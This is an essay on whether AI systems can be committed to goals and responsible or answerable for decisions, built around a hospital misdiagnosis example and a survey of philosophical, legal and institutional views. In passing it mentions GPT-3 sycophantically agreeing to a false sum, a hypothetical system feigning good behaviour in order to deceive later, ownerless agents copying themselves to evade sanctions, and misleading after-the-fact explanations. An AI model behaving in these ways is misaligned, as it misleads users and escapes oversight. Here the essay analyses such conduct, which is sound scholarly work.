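The proposed test builds on resource-rationality, an idea from cognitive science. A strategy is resource-rational if it serves a given goal in a given environment better than any other strategy available to a system with the same constraints. Constraints include memory, speed and hunger, and for a language model, the text it is currently working from. A rule of thumb for choosing chess moves might be best for a program that can look five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead.

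If investigators count enough constraints, every system is resource-rational. Suppose someone upgrades the chess program but it keeps using its old rule. It still performs as well as possible for a program that can't change its rule. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, but requires investigators to identify real physical facts that cause the poor performance, so that they can't invent a constraint to excuse each error.

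How a system responds when its constraints change reveals its commitments. Meta-reflection is the capacity to stay resource-rational through such changes by noticing that a strategy no longer works well and switching to a better one. Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity with respect to that goal.

The changes have to make the task harder or easier, so printing a test on paper of a different colour wouldn't show whether a student can adapt. A student who normally needs an hour for the test and does equally well in 45 minutes has adapted. A system sometimes maintains its performance by working harder, in which case the tester has to look for signs of the extra work, such as a longer computing time.

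The capacity usually has limits, which indicate how strong the commitment is. One vegan might eat meat when very hungry with nothing else available, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third not even then. One commitment is stronger than another if the constraints that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. This definition leaves many pairs unranked, such as the commitments of a vegan who eats meat to avoid offending a host and one who eats it when a restaurant serves nothing else.

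The test can also distinguish between people who behave identically. Two vegans might both eat meat on the island, one thinking this is wrong but unable to resist, the other thinking veganism allows an exception for survival. If both took a drug that increased their grit, the first might stop eating meat, but the second would continue. Fleig-Goldstein infers that the first has a limited commitment to strict veganism and the second a full commitment to a less strict norm.

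A user can intervene on an AI system by typing a sentence. If users told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often apologise and agree. GPT-4 kept answering 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a real but limited commitment to rational norms, because GPT-4 gave the true answer rather than the one that would please the user. Some image generators failed a comparable test. When asked for a room with no elephant in it, they drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another one. The first elephant might have been an ordinary mistake, but repeating it after every correction suggests that the generators had little commitment to rational norms.

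### Twelve cases and a time limit

In a hypothetical example, a system has 12 patients to diagnose. Careful analysis takes 10 seconds per case and is right 95% of the time, while quick analysis takes 2 seconds and is right 80% of the time. With 120 seconds of computing time, the system can analyse every case carefully and get 11.4 right on average.

Then the hospital cuts the time to 60 seconds. A system with a fixed strategy continues to analyse each case carefully, finishes six and gets 5.7 right. A system that adapts can analyse some cases quickly. Analysing all 12 quickly would take 24 seconds, and each careful analysis takes 8 seconds more than a quick one, so the remaining 36 seconds are enough to analyse four cases carefully. With the other eight analysed quickly, the system gets 3.8 + 6.4 = 10.2 right, the most that any combination can achieve.

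| Computing time | Fixed strategy | Adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 12 careful, 11.4 right | 12 careful, 11.4 right |
| 60 seconds | 6 careful, 5.7 right | 4 careful and 8 quick, 10.2 right |
| 24 seconds | 2 careful, 1.9 right | 12 quick, 9.6 right |

A full test would also restore the lost time. The system would fail this part of the test if it kept to its mixture of careful and quick analysis, because it would get 10.2 right when it could have got 11.4.

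The adaptive system has optimised well, but so has factory scheduling software, which few people would say is committed to the truth about anything. The system would also behave the same way if its real goal were to please the hospital's managers, provided that they judged it by how many diagnoses it got right.

Fleig-Goldstein responds by accepting that commitments can be very modest. A laptop that switches to less demanding methods when its battery is low already displays meta-reflection. A smart toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it still made toast when unplugged, fetched bread when it had none, and ordered more when the bread box was empty. Even a stream that flows downhill around obstacles might have a commitment of sorts. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that commitments come in degrees, and that weak ones like these don't make anything a responsible agent.

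Fleig-Goldstein also considers a system that recycles only to win people's trust so that it can mislead them later, and says that it is still committed to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceiving people. By the same reasoning, a system that diagnosed patients correctly only to please the managers would still have a limited commitment to correct diagnosis.

But a doctor who relies on the system needs to know what it will do when the truth and the managers' wishes diverge. Imposing a time limit can't show this, because accuracy serves both goals. A better test would make the two goals conflict, as the false sum did for GPT-4. For example, the hospital could tell the system that a senior consultant expects pneumonia and see whether it still reports heart failure. Fleig-Goldstein's account allows for such tests, so the 12 cases don't refute it, but they show that adapting to a shortage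 of time is weak evidence of a commitment to truth.

The result also depends on which goal the tester sets. If the goal is to get the most diagnoses right, the adaptive system does better. If the goal is never to report a diagnosis that is less than 90% likely to be right, the fixed strategy succeeds and the adaptive one fails eight times. Fleig-Goldstein lets the tester set the goal to avoid guessing at the system's own goal, and a series of tests could narrow down which goal best fits its behaviour. Still, a conscientious doctor in this position would warn colleagues that eight of the diagnoses were rushed. Neither strategy includes such a warning, though giving one is closer to answering for a conclusion than dividing up the time well is.

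Addiction is a harder case for the claim that meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment. A man addicted to a drug may borrow money when he runs out, and find another dealer if his goes to prison. He adapts to each new constraint, so on Fleig-Goldstein's account he is committed to taking the drug. Yet he may sincerely think he ought to stop. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the man also has a weak commitment to stopping, which treatment would bring out. But then, by this test, he has two conflicting commitments, and the test doesn't establish which one he would defend if asked to justify himself.

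This affects one of the main advantages that Fleig-Goldstein claims for the test. A system might lie when asked about its commitments, so its answers are only indirect evidence, whereas observing meta-reflection is supposed to entail that a commitment exists. The entailment holds only if meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment, which anyone who thinks a machine's states mean nothing to the machine will deny. The claim that meta-reflection is necessary for commitment is more convincing, because a system that abandons a correct diagnosis as soon as someone objects can hardly be committed to it.

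### Which failures count against a system

Even committed people fail, and Fleig-Goldstein thinks how others should respond depends on the cause. Suppose a driver misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was overtaking dangerously at that moment, the failure is excusable. If the driver was upset about work, it is forgivable, and they deserve a fine but can keep their licence. If the driver was drunk and does the same thing twice more, the failures undermine their competence and they should lose their licence.

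The hospital's system could fail in similar ways. If nobody gave it the note about the man's ankles, its failure would be excusable. If it had the note and overlooked it, but took swollen ankles into account after a doctor pointed out the mistake, its failure would be forgivable. If it kept ignoring swollen ankles however often doctors objected, Fleig-Goldstein would call it incompetent. Blaming it would then be pointless, and the hospital should stop using it.

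AI systems also fail in ways that people don't. An image change too small for people to see can make a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know roughly how to respond to a driver who was texting, but they have no settled practice for failures like this one. Fleig-Goldstein says people will have to work out which of these failures to tolerate, even in systems that have fewer accidents than human drivers.

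The rule for sorting these failures may put the same failure in both categories. Excusable constraints are those an agent can't reasonably improve by itself, while competence-undermining constraints leave an agent unable to improve enough. If a developer fixes an AI system's parameters before release, the system can't remove a lasting blind spot, so the blind spot looks both excusable and disqualifying.

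The difference seems to depend on how much the failure matters for the job. Nobody expects a doctor to have a perfect memory, but, as Fleig-Goldstein observes, people would not tolerate a pocket calculator that got one answer in a hundred wrong. They judge the calculator by the role they have given it. Fleig-Goldstein leaves open whether such judgements track moral facts or are practical decisions. Either way, people have to decide what to demand of a system as well as measure its capacities.

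### Responsibility as a status that societies assign

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that includes what someone owes to others (their responsibilities) and what others owe to them (their rights). On this view, communities decide who is a person, with no hidden fact to determine the answer, and they have changed their minds whenever new circumstances required it.

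A society can assign rights and responsibilities separately. It could make an AI system open to sanctions without letting it vote, just as a person can have the right to use land without the right to sell it. Fenoglio left open whether future institutions could give machines the standing to make commitments. Leibo and colleagues think they could, and that the useful question is which obligations to assign to which systems.

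Their main precedent is the ship. Maritime law allows a claimant to sue a ship because its owners may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies. A court can seize the ship and, if nobody comes forward to settle the claim, sell it, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. Another precedent is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognises it as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. The river's legal status mostly concerns such duties towards it, whereas the ship's mostly concerns its liability to others.

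For an AI system to have responsibilities, people must be able to identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. Leibo and colleagues are especially concerned with AI agents that have no owner. An agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running after the person who built it dies. If it harmed somebody years later, there might be no one to sue. The law could therefore require such agents to register and to hold capital or insurance. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that limited the owner's liability.

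Courts could then take the agent's money or cancel its registration. But the agent might copy itself and register again, like a company that shuts down to escape its debts and reopens under a new name. To prevent this, Leibo and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent record of which agent created which. They also describe a system where an agent's supervisors and peers would share some of the consequences if they had failed to monitor it.

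Such a scheme could get compensation to the man with heart failure. It would make the system accountable in a sense, since a court could sanction it and make it pay, but it would not make the system answerable, which requires being able to give reasons. A ship can't explain why it ran aground, so the court asks the captain. Similarly, a hospital rule requiring heart monitors to justify their readings would not give the monitors any reasons to offer.

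Leibo and colleagues could agree, because they recommend assigning an obligation only when doing so is useful. A duty to justify conclusions is useful only if the system can give its reasons and change its conclusions when those reasons turn out to be bad. A society that wanted to assign this duty would therefore need the kind of test that Fleig-Goldstein proposes.

One example from Leibo and colleagues involves reasoning more directly. Two businesses might let an AI system settle a dispute because they think it is more impartial than a person. Leibo and colleagues note that people trust human judges partly because a higher court can hear an appeal and because judges can face consequences for misconduct. Their proposals deal mainly with consequences, but an appeal doesn't have to punish anyone. The higher court reads the judge's reasons and overturns the decision if they are bad. A person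 or another system could review an AI arbiter's reasons in the same way, as long as the written reasons were the ones that produced the decision.

### How people assign responsibility in practice

If communities confer responsibility, then what responsibility their members are willing to confer on an AI system is relevant. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) surveyed people in the United States about bail decisions. They used 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts used the COMPAS tool to score each defendant's risk of reoffending or failing to appear. For the survey, Lima and colleagues converted scores of 1 to 5 into advice to grant bail and scores of 6 to 10 into advice to refuse it.

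In one experiment, 200 people read about a judge who followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. In a second experiment, 194 people read about decisions made by either an AI program or a human judge. Each person read eight cases, half of them involving AI, and learned whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. They then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker, covering eight meanings of "responsible", from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

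The table shows how much higher the ratings were for humans than for AI, after statistical adjustment. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Statement about the human or AI | As adviser | As decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Has the authority | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Has the necessary skills | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Has the task | 0.33* | 0.28* |
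| Should ensure a good outcome | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Caused the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Deserves praise | 0.13 | 0.46* |
| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

People agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker, whether human or AI, should justify what it had done. They were least willing to assign blame or a duty to pay compensation, so humans and AI received similarly low levels of blame. A small, statistically insignificant difference also doesn't prove that people regard the two as equal.

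People's ratings of whether someone had the task, the authority, the skills and the duty to ensure a good outcome tended to go together, as did their ratings of causation, blame, praise and compensation. The duty to justify belonged to neither group. This suggests that people distinguish being asked for reasons from being blamed, as Shoemaker does, but a survey can't show that the distinction is correct and that Smith is wrong.

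People who agreed that the AI program "should justify" its advice may have thought that the program itself owed someone an answer, or only that courts shouldn't use software that comes without an explanation. Lima and colleagues conclude that high-stakes systems need to be explainable, which fits either reading. The program in the survey gave no reasons, so people assigned it a duty it had shown no sign it could carry out. The participants were also younger and more liberal than the US population, and they answered before conversational AI was common. The survey suggests that the public might accept a rule requiring AI systems to justify themselves, but it can't show that such a rule would work.

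### The comparison with corporations

Corporations are the most familiar artificial entities that people hold responsible. List argues that they are agents in their own right, because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them. List says a corporation is in this respect a kind of artificial intelligence made up of people instead of electronics.

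List illustrates why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet nobody was legally responsible to the extent that seemed fitting. Holding the company itself responsible might have made up the shortfall. But List doesn't think a shortfall is enough to make something responsible, since a hurricane can also do great damage that nobody is to blame for.

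On List's account, an agent fit for responsibility must be able to judge right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must also have access to the relevant information and control over its choices. A well-run company can meet these conditions through, for example, an ethics committee and a compliance department. Such a company is "conversable", the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for an agent that can give reasons when people challenge its actions with reasons. List sees no barrier in principle to a conversable AI system, but wrote in 2021 that he was not claiming any yet existed.

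List argues that autonomous systems should make high-stakes decisions only if they, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility for what the systems do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison between AI systems and corporations altogether, because corporations consist of people and act through them. They imagine a racist programmer who writes software for approving mortgages. The programmer later gives up their racist beliefs, but the software keeps making racist decisions. If all the members of a racist organisation gave up their racist beliefs, they argue,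 the organisation's behaviour would change too.

The contrast with organisations is less sharp for language models. A bank could explain to a model why the model's lending pattern was unfair, and the model might change its decisions for the rest of that session. But someone else would still have to make the change permanent, whereas the reformed members of an organisation can rewrite its rules themselves.

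Bhargava and Velasquez leave open the possibility that AI systems can be responsible. They think the case for machines is in one way easier to make than the case for corporations. A corporation can do only what its members make it do, so it nearly always has an excuse, like a person whose brain is controlled by an evil neuroscientist. An AI system that acts on its own lacks this excuse. Bhargava and Velasquez therefore advise anyone who believes in AI responsibility to argue for it directly. Corporate law may be a precedent for making robots legal persons, but it doesn't show that robots have the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

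The difference matters most when someone asks for reasons. Suppose the man's family asks the hospital why it treated him for pneumonia. The hospital answers through a person, perhaps its medical director, who reads the notes, questions the doctor and admits that the diagnosis did not account for the man's ankles. The director has to understand the objection and find out what went wrong. The director also commits the hospital, since the family can complain if it repeats the mistake, and risks their own reputation if the explanation is false.

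List acknowledges that a corporation may be conversable only because its members are, and that an AI system has no members. He replies that conversability doesn't depend on one mechanism, so a machine could achieve it in another way. That is plausible for understanding and investigating. A language model can read the notes and discuss the objection, and developers can assign one part of a system to criticise another, as Microsoft did with its panel of simulated doctors.

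The reply is less convincing about commitment. When the medical director admits the mistake, the hospital has a reason to change how it treats the next patient, and certain people have the job of making sure it does. The system's statement "I should have considered the ankles" commits nobody to anything unless someone has arranged for it to. A registered fund like the one Leibo and colleagues propose would put money at stake, but whoever supplied the money would bear the loss, unless the system had earned it.

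The hospital could appoint a doctor to speak for the system, as a director speaks for a company. The family would then have someone who could explain the diagnosis and promise to do better. But a director can ask colleagues what they were thinking and hold them to their answers. The doctor could only get more output from the system or work through the case again. If the doctor worked through it again, the family would hear the doctor's own reasons.

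## The view that the people who deploy a system carry all the responsibility

Many philosophers would say that people owed the man's family an answer all along, whether or not the hospital had appointed someone to speak for the system. They would argue that only persons can be responsible for anything, and that because persons build every AI system and decide to use it, any responsibility for its advice lies with persons.

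The argument applies even to complex, reliable AI. If a system diagnosed better than any doctor, people would still have chosen to rely on it. Those people include developers and individual users, but much of the responsibility falls on the deployer, because the system affects no patients until a hospital uses it.

### Why responsibility stays with people

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, gave an influential version of the argument in 2006. On the traditional account of moral agency, an agent's behaviour has to come from an intention to act, which comes from the agent's freedom. Johnson thinks computers can meet the other conditions, such as behaving in ways that affect people, but not this one. Still, people create and use computers for a purpose, which sets them apart from falling rocks. When a doctor prescribes antibiotics on a system's advice, the designer, the system and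 the doctor all contribute to the outcome. Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three, although the system isn't a moral agent.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in 2010 that robots should be "slaves". She meant that people should own robots and use them as tools, and shouldn't build any that they would owe better treatment. She argued that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it learns, and that if they treat it as a person, they are likely to put resources and responsibility in the wrong place.

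Johnson's argument is about what computers are, while Bryson's is largely about what people should make. The difference would matter if someone built a system that passed Fleig-Goldstein's tests of commitment. Johnson would have to deny that the system really intended anything, but Bryson could leave that open and say that its makers should have built something else.

In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue that a responsible agent must be able to deliberate normally and must recognise this ability as its own. Sanctioning such an agent serves a purpose because it shows everyone that the act was wrong and gives people a motive to follow the rules. Sanctioning software would send no such message, since nobody would regard the act as the software's own. They compare AI systems to offenders whom a court finds dangerous but not responsible. The authorities can suspend,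 reprogram or destroy a system to prevent further harm, but the duties remain with the people who programmed and used it.

The claim that nobody would see the act as the software's own is doubtful. In the bail survey, people blamed AI about as much as they blamed humans. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites similar results from medicine and self-driving cars. People may be wrong to blame AI, but then the case against blaming it has to rest on what machines lack, not on how the public would react.

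Verdicchio and Perin also quote a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, that moral responsibility, "in whatever sense, cannot be allocated or shifted to 'autonomous' technology". The Group includes causality in responsibility, along with blame, liability and the duty to give an account. Read literally, the statement goes too far, since a software fault can cause a wrong prescription. It is more plausible about blame and the duty to give an account.

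Some defenders of the view go further and treat an algorithm's behaviour as only the combined decisions of its designers and users. That was a reasonable description of older AI, in which programmers wrote the rules. Verdicchio and Perin explain that in machine learning, people set the goal and the rules develop during training. If the hospital's system came to treat one ward's printed label as a sign of pneumonia, nobody decided that it should. People did decide which X-rays to train it on, how to test it and whether to buy it. Others can criticise those decisions, but that is different from criticising the system's inference from the label to pneumonia.

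### Taking responsibility by saying so

Suppose the hospital's medical director tells the family, "I take responsibility for this." If the director did nothing wrong, it is unclear what these words could change. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that they can create a new duty. People already have similar powers. A patient who consents to an operation permits something that would otherwise be an assault, and a person who makes a promise becomes obliged to keep it.

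Kiener first considers a rival proposal by Champagne and Tonkens about autonomous weapons. They suggest that a senior enough commander could give a "blank check", accepting in advance the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. They think the post should require this. They point out that patients who consent to surgery accept some of its risks, and that people who take a job accept new duties.

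Kiener objects that blame implies fault. If the commander took every reasonable care, blame is inappropriate even if the commander volunteered for it, just as people don't deserve hatred merely because they declare that they do. If the commander was careless, blame is appropriate whether or not the commander volunteered for it.

Champagne and Tonkens could fall back on strict liability, under which a court can convict someone without proof of fault. Kiener replies that the law mostly reserves this for lesser offences with little stigma, whereas the commander might be held liable for the killing of people who had surrendered. The arrangement would be fairer if commanders could freely refuse liability, but the freer they are to refuse, the less certain it is that anyone will accept it.

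Kiener's own proposal concerns answerability, which Kiener defines as a duty to give the people entitled to ask an explanation of what happened. It can bring further duties, such as apologising, checking on those harmed and preventing a repetition. Kiener's argument starts from the philosopher David Owens's view that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who receives a promise can hold the other person to it or release them from it.

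According to Kiener, people harmed by an AI system have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an explanation, because this treats the harm as more than bad luck or an insurance claim, and they want to be able to demand the explanation or waive it. The people involved in causing the harm also benefit from being able to offer one. But the victims' interest doesn't create the duty by itself, and someone has to take it on. Kiener isn't obliged to paint a neighbour's house just because the neighbour would like that obligation to exist.

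Kiener limits the power to take responsibility to people involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility could insult the victims or distract them from the people who should come forward. Taking responsibility is more valuable the closer people were to the harm and the more their contribution mattered. It makes them answerable, but not liable to blame or punishment. Since taking responsibility is usually optional, it may not happen. Kiener thinks it can be obligatory when the harm is severe and nobody else can do it meaningfully, and that institutions can make it a condition of certain posts. Even then, Kiener doesn't expect it to close every responsibility gap.

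This is a good account of what the medical director could do for the family. But Kiener uses "answerability" in a weaker sense than Smith or Shoemaker, because the harm doesn't have to reflect any judgement by the person who answers for it. The director can therefore become answerable for a diagnosis without having held any view about the man's lungs.

### Snow, wolves and reasons to believe

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to who should take the blame after something goes wrong. A person might be willing to accept blame for a bad decision yet do little to avoid making it. Before deciding, a responsible person also asks what they need to know to get the decision right.

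Babushkina illustrates this with an invented case. Someone is deciding whether to adopt an animal they can't see. A system called the "Best Classification System Ever" estimates from a photograph how likely the animal is to be a dog. The system has a high success rate at telling wolves from dogs that look like wolves. But all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and it has learned to detect the snow. The person making the decision doesn't know this.

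If someone adopts an animal because an AI system identified it as a dog, and it turns out to be a wolf, "I thought it was a dog" explains the adoption but doesn't justify it. Justifying it would require a good reason to believe the animal was a dog and, since the only evidence was the system's output, a good reason to trust that output. Babushkina concludes that anyone who uses an AI output in a decision has a duty to evaluate it as a reason for acting. This is partly a moral duty, because other people could be hurt, and partly a duty to have proper grounds for one's beliefs. If the output turns out to be a poor reason, the person doesn't know enough to decide, since the animal could still be a dog.

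A high success rate isn't enough. Suppose a shelter photographs 50 animals indoors, of which 45 are dogs and five are wolves. None of the pictures has snow in it, so the system calls all 50 animals dogs and is right 90% of the time. Anyone who knew how many dogs the shelter had could have matched this without looking at the pictures. The output gives no information about any particular animal, because the system would have given the same answer for a wolf.

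Babushkina also draws the stronger conclusion that people should never rely on AI in a decision without some other way of checking the truth. She argues that AI systems don't aim at truth, so a correct belief based on a neural network's output is largely a matter of luck and isn't knowledge. Part of her argument is that nothing guarantees a correct classification in a new case. But blood tests don't guarantee a correct result either, and doctors can still learn from them that a patient is anaemic. If the shelter had tested the classifier on hundreds of dogs and wolves photographed indoors, and it had nearly always identified both correctly, "dog" would be a good reason to believe that the next animal was a dog. The duty to evaluate an output is well supported, but evaluating it doesn't always require a second method.

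It is also unclear who can carry out this duty. Babushkina says that a person who can't confirm the output should either not act on it or accept that they are taking a risk. A family can leave the animal at the shelter, but a doctor can't put off treating a man who is struggling to breathe. A doctor on a night shift also can't retest a classifier on X-rays that lack the ward's label, so the developer or the hospital has to do that beforehand. Babushkina thinks that users generally remain free and able to find the relevant information, so they may be to blame if they let their own judgement decline. That is fair to a doctor who ignores the hospital's test results, but not to one whose hospital never ran tests.

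### How institutions apply the view

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes this position on military software that helps choose targets. It gives its reasons in observations published with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Under international humanitarian law, the people who plan and carry out an attack must judge, for example, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They can use software to inform this judgement, but responsibility for it "cannot be transferred to a machine or computer program". The ICRC adds that someone who relies on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to have met their legal obligations.

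"Cannot" might mean that a transfer is impossible or that the law forbids it. If it is impossible, commanders don't need a rule against it. But they can still arrange things so that nobody makes the judgement, and this is much of what worries the ICRC. It cites Holland Michel's finding that people may be willing to assess a complex system's output but unable to do so meaningfully. Software can also merge several steps that each used to involve a person into one recommendation that somebody approves or rejects. By some estimates, it could cut the time for finding and analysing a target from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds.

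The ICRC wants users to have enough time to think and to be able to understand the outputs, challenge them and check them against other sources. Under these conditions, it is not enough for an officer to accept the consequences, because somebody must also do the reasoning that the law requires.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on people in civilian life, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The hospital would normally be the deployer in the X-ray case.

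Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Helping people notice this tendency is easier than making sure they resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming the bias in the law.

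The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use and notify the authorities if the system may present a risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These rules reflect the fact that a doctor can't oversee a system properly without the hospital's help.

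Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk rules were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The oversight duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* puts medical devices, which would include software that reads X-rays, in the second group.

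Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union also softened a duty that covers all deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

### Answering for a result without having the reasons

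None of these duties guarantees that anyone can say why a system's conclusion was right or wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case mentioned in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a Canadian tribunal declined to treat an airline's chatbot as a legal entity separate from the airline. The chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline had to compensate him, and nobody needed to explain how the chatbot had reached its answer. The airline knew the right answer because its staff had written the policy, but a hospital has no document that states what is wrong with a patient.

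Kiener's account leaves the same problem. A promise to deliver a parcel creates a duty to deliver it but doesn't produce the parcel. Likewise, the medical director can take on a duty to explain the diagnosis without having an explanation. The director can still apologise, investigate and change the hospital's procedures, which may be most of what the family wants. But if the family asks why anyone concluded that the patient had pneumonia, the question can't be answered unless someone has reasons for that conclusion.

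The doctor may have reasons for the conclusion. If the doctor examined the man and weighed the evidence, the conclusion is the doctor's own, and the family can criticise the doctor's reasoning in the ordinary way. Much the same is true if the doctor only read the system's rationale and agreed with it, because the findings it cites are evidence of infection and are now the doctor's reasons. The argument is equally good whether or not the system really relied on the ward's label, just as a good argument remains good when a student copies it from someone who didn't believe it.

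This is the best reply defenders of the view have, but it covers only the evidence in the rationale, which left out the man's ankles. To justify assuming that nothing important was missing, the doctor would need to know how the system selects what to include, or how often it omits something that would change the diagnosis.

The doctor could appeal to the system's record instead, as a nurse can with a thermometer. But suppose that 100 of the 1,000 earlier patients with a score of 78% had swollen ankles, and that only 20 of those 100 had pneumonia:

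| Earlier patients with a score of 78% | Number | Had pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| Without swollen ankles | 900 | 760 | 84% |
| With swollen ankles | 100 | 20 | 20% |

In the example, the record is now a reason to doubt the man's diagnosis. But people can use a record this way only if somebody has collected the right figures and somebody else has noticed that they apply. The developer may have the test results but not know about this patient, while the doctor can see his ankles but may never have seen the results. Each can answer for their own part, but nobody may have had all the reasons that would have shown the diagnosis to be wrong.

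Asking the system to explain itself may not help. Lima and colleagues distinguish transparent models, which a person can follow, from systems that produce an explanation after the decision. A simple formula that adds up a few symptoms is transparent, so a doctor can repeat the calculation and see that it doesn't include ankles. Explanations produced afterwards can be misleading. They can also make the system look like an agent with its own reasons, which draws attention away from its designers. Lima and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this to escape blame. They also worry that people will expect patients to share the responsibility because an explanation seems to give patients some control over the decision.

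Records of human approval have a similar weakness. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's article points out that an organisation may log who approved an output but not how long that person looked at it. The organisation then can't prove that the person thought about the output. Such a log would help a court find someone to hold responsible for the man's treatment, but his family couldn't use it to find out whether anyone had considered heart failure.

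Defenders of the view could argue that if people carry all the responsibility, they shouldn't use a system for decisions they can't give reasons for. The hospital might then choose a transparent model, or require doctors to reach their own diagnosis before seeing the system's. ComplexDiscovery proposes a similar rule for debate, that no organisation should deploy an AI agent it couldn't explain under oath.

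How strict the rule is depends on what counts as an explanation. If a good record with similar patients is enough, a hospital that keeps suitable figures can use many systems whose workings nobody understands. A much stricter version would require somebody to be able to justify each diagnosis from the patient's own symptoms. A hospital that followed it might have to turn down a system that misdiagnosed fewer patients than its doctors did.

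## The view that part of the responsibility reaches no one

Suppose the hospital keeps the more accurate system, tests it thoroughly and trains its doctors to use it. The system will still misdiagnose some patients, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen or prevented a particular misdiagnosis. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in such cases.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives an influential argument for this view. It assumes that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between courses of action. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine tells the operator what the machine will do, which lets the operator control it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody has enough control. If a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars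 falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it, people blame no one and society bears the cost.

Matthias argues that learning systems make such cases much more common. When programmers wrote every instruction, every error was theirs, but nobody can tell directly from a neural network what it has learned. Some systems also keep learning while people use them. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower, and one day an executive misses a meeting after waiting half an hour for it to arrive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation.

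Another example is a system that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A false alarm can cause a patient distress and expense, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, since the programmer did the best anyone could. A pathologist could check each result and take responsibility for it, but the system is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and it would be unnecessary if an expert were always there to check it.

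The argument also assumes that the system itself can't be responsible, as *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out. Anyone who thinks an AI system could qualify as a responsible reasoner would reject that assumption.

The claim about foresight is weaker than it looks, because the designers of the cancer system knew that some patients would get false alarms, even though they couldn't know which ones. Matthias replies that a statistic about overall performance doesn't guarantee that a machine won't go wrong, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But people are often responsible for risks even when they can't identify who will be harmed. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, doesn't know which child might step into the road. Patients can likewise ask the designers why they accepted so many false alarms, and the designers can give reasons. If a developer freezes a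 system's parameters before release, the system also won't change as the lift did, so a hospital can test the same model it will use.

Some harms will occur even when everyone takes proper care. Nobody is to blame for them, but the same is true when a well-tested drug causes a rare reaction.

### Would a gap matter?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard doubts that technology creates a responsibility gap, and Peter Königs doubts that a gap would matter much. Part of the dispute is about what "responsibility" means, since someone might owe an explanation for a harm even when there is nobody to punish.

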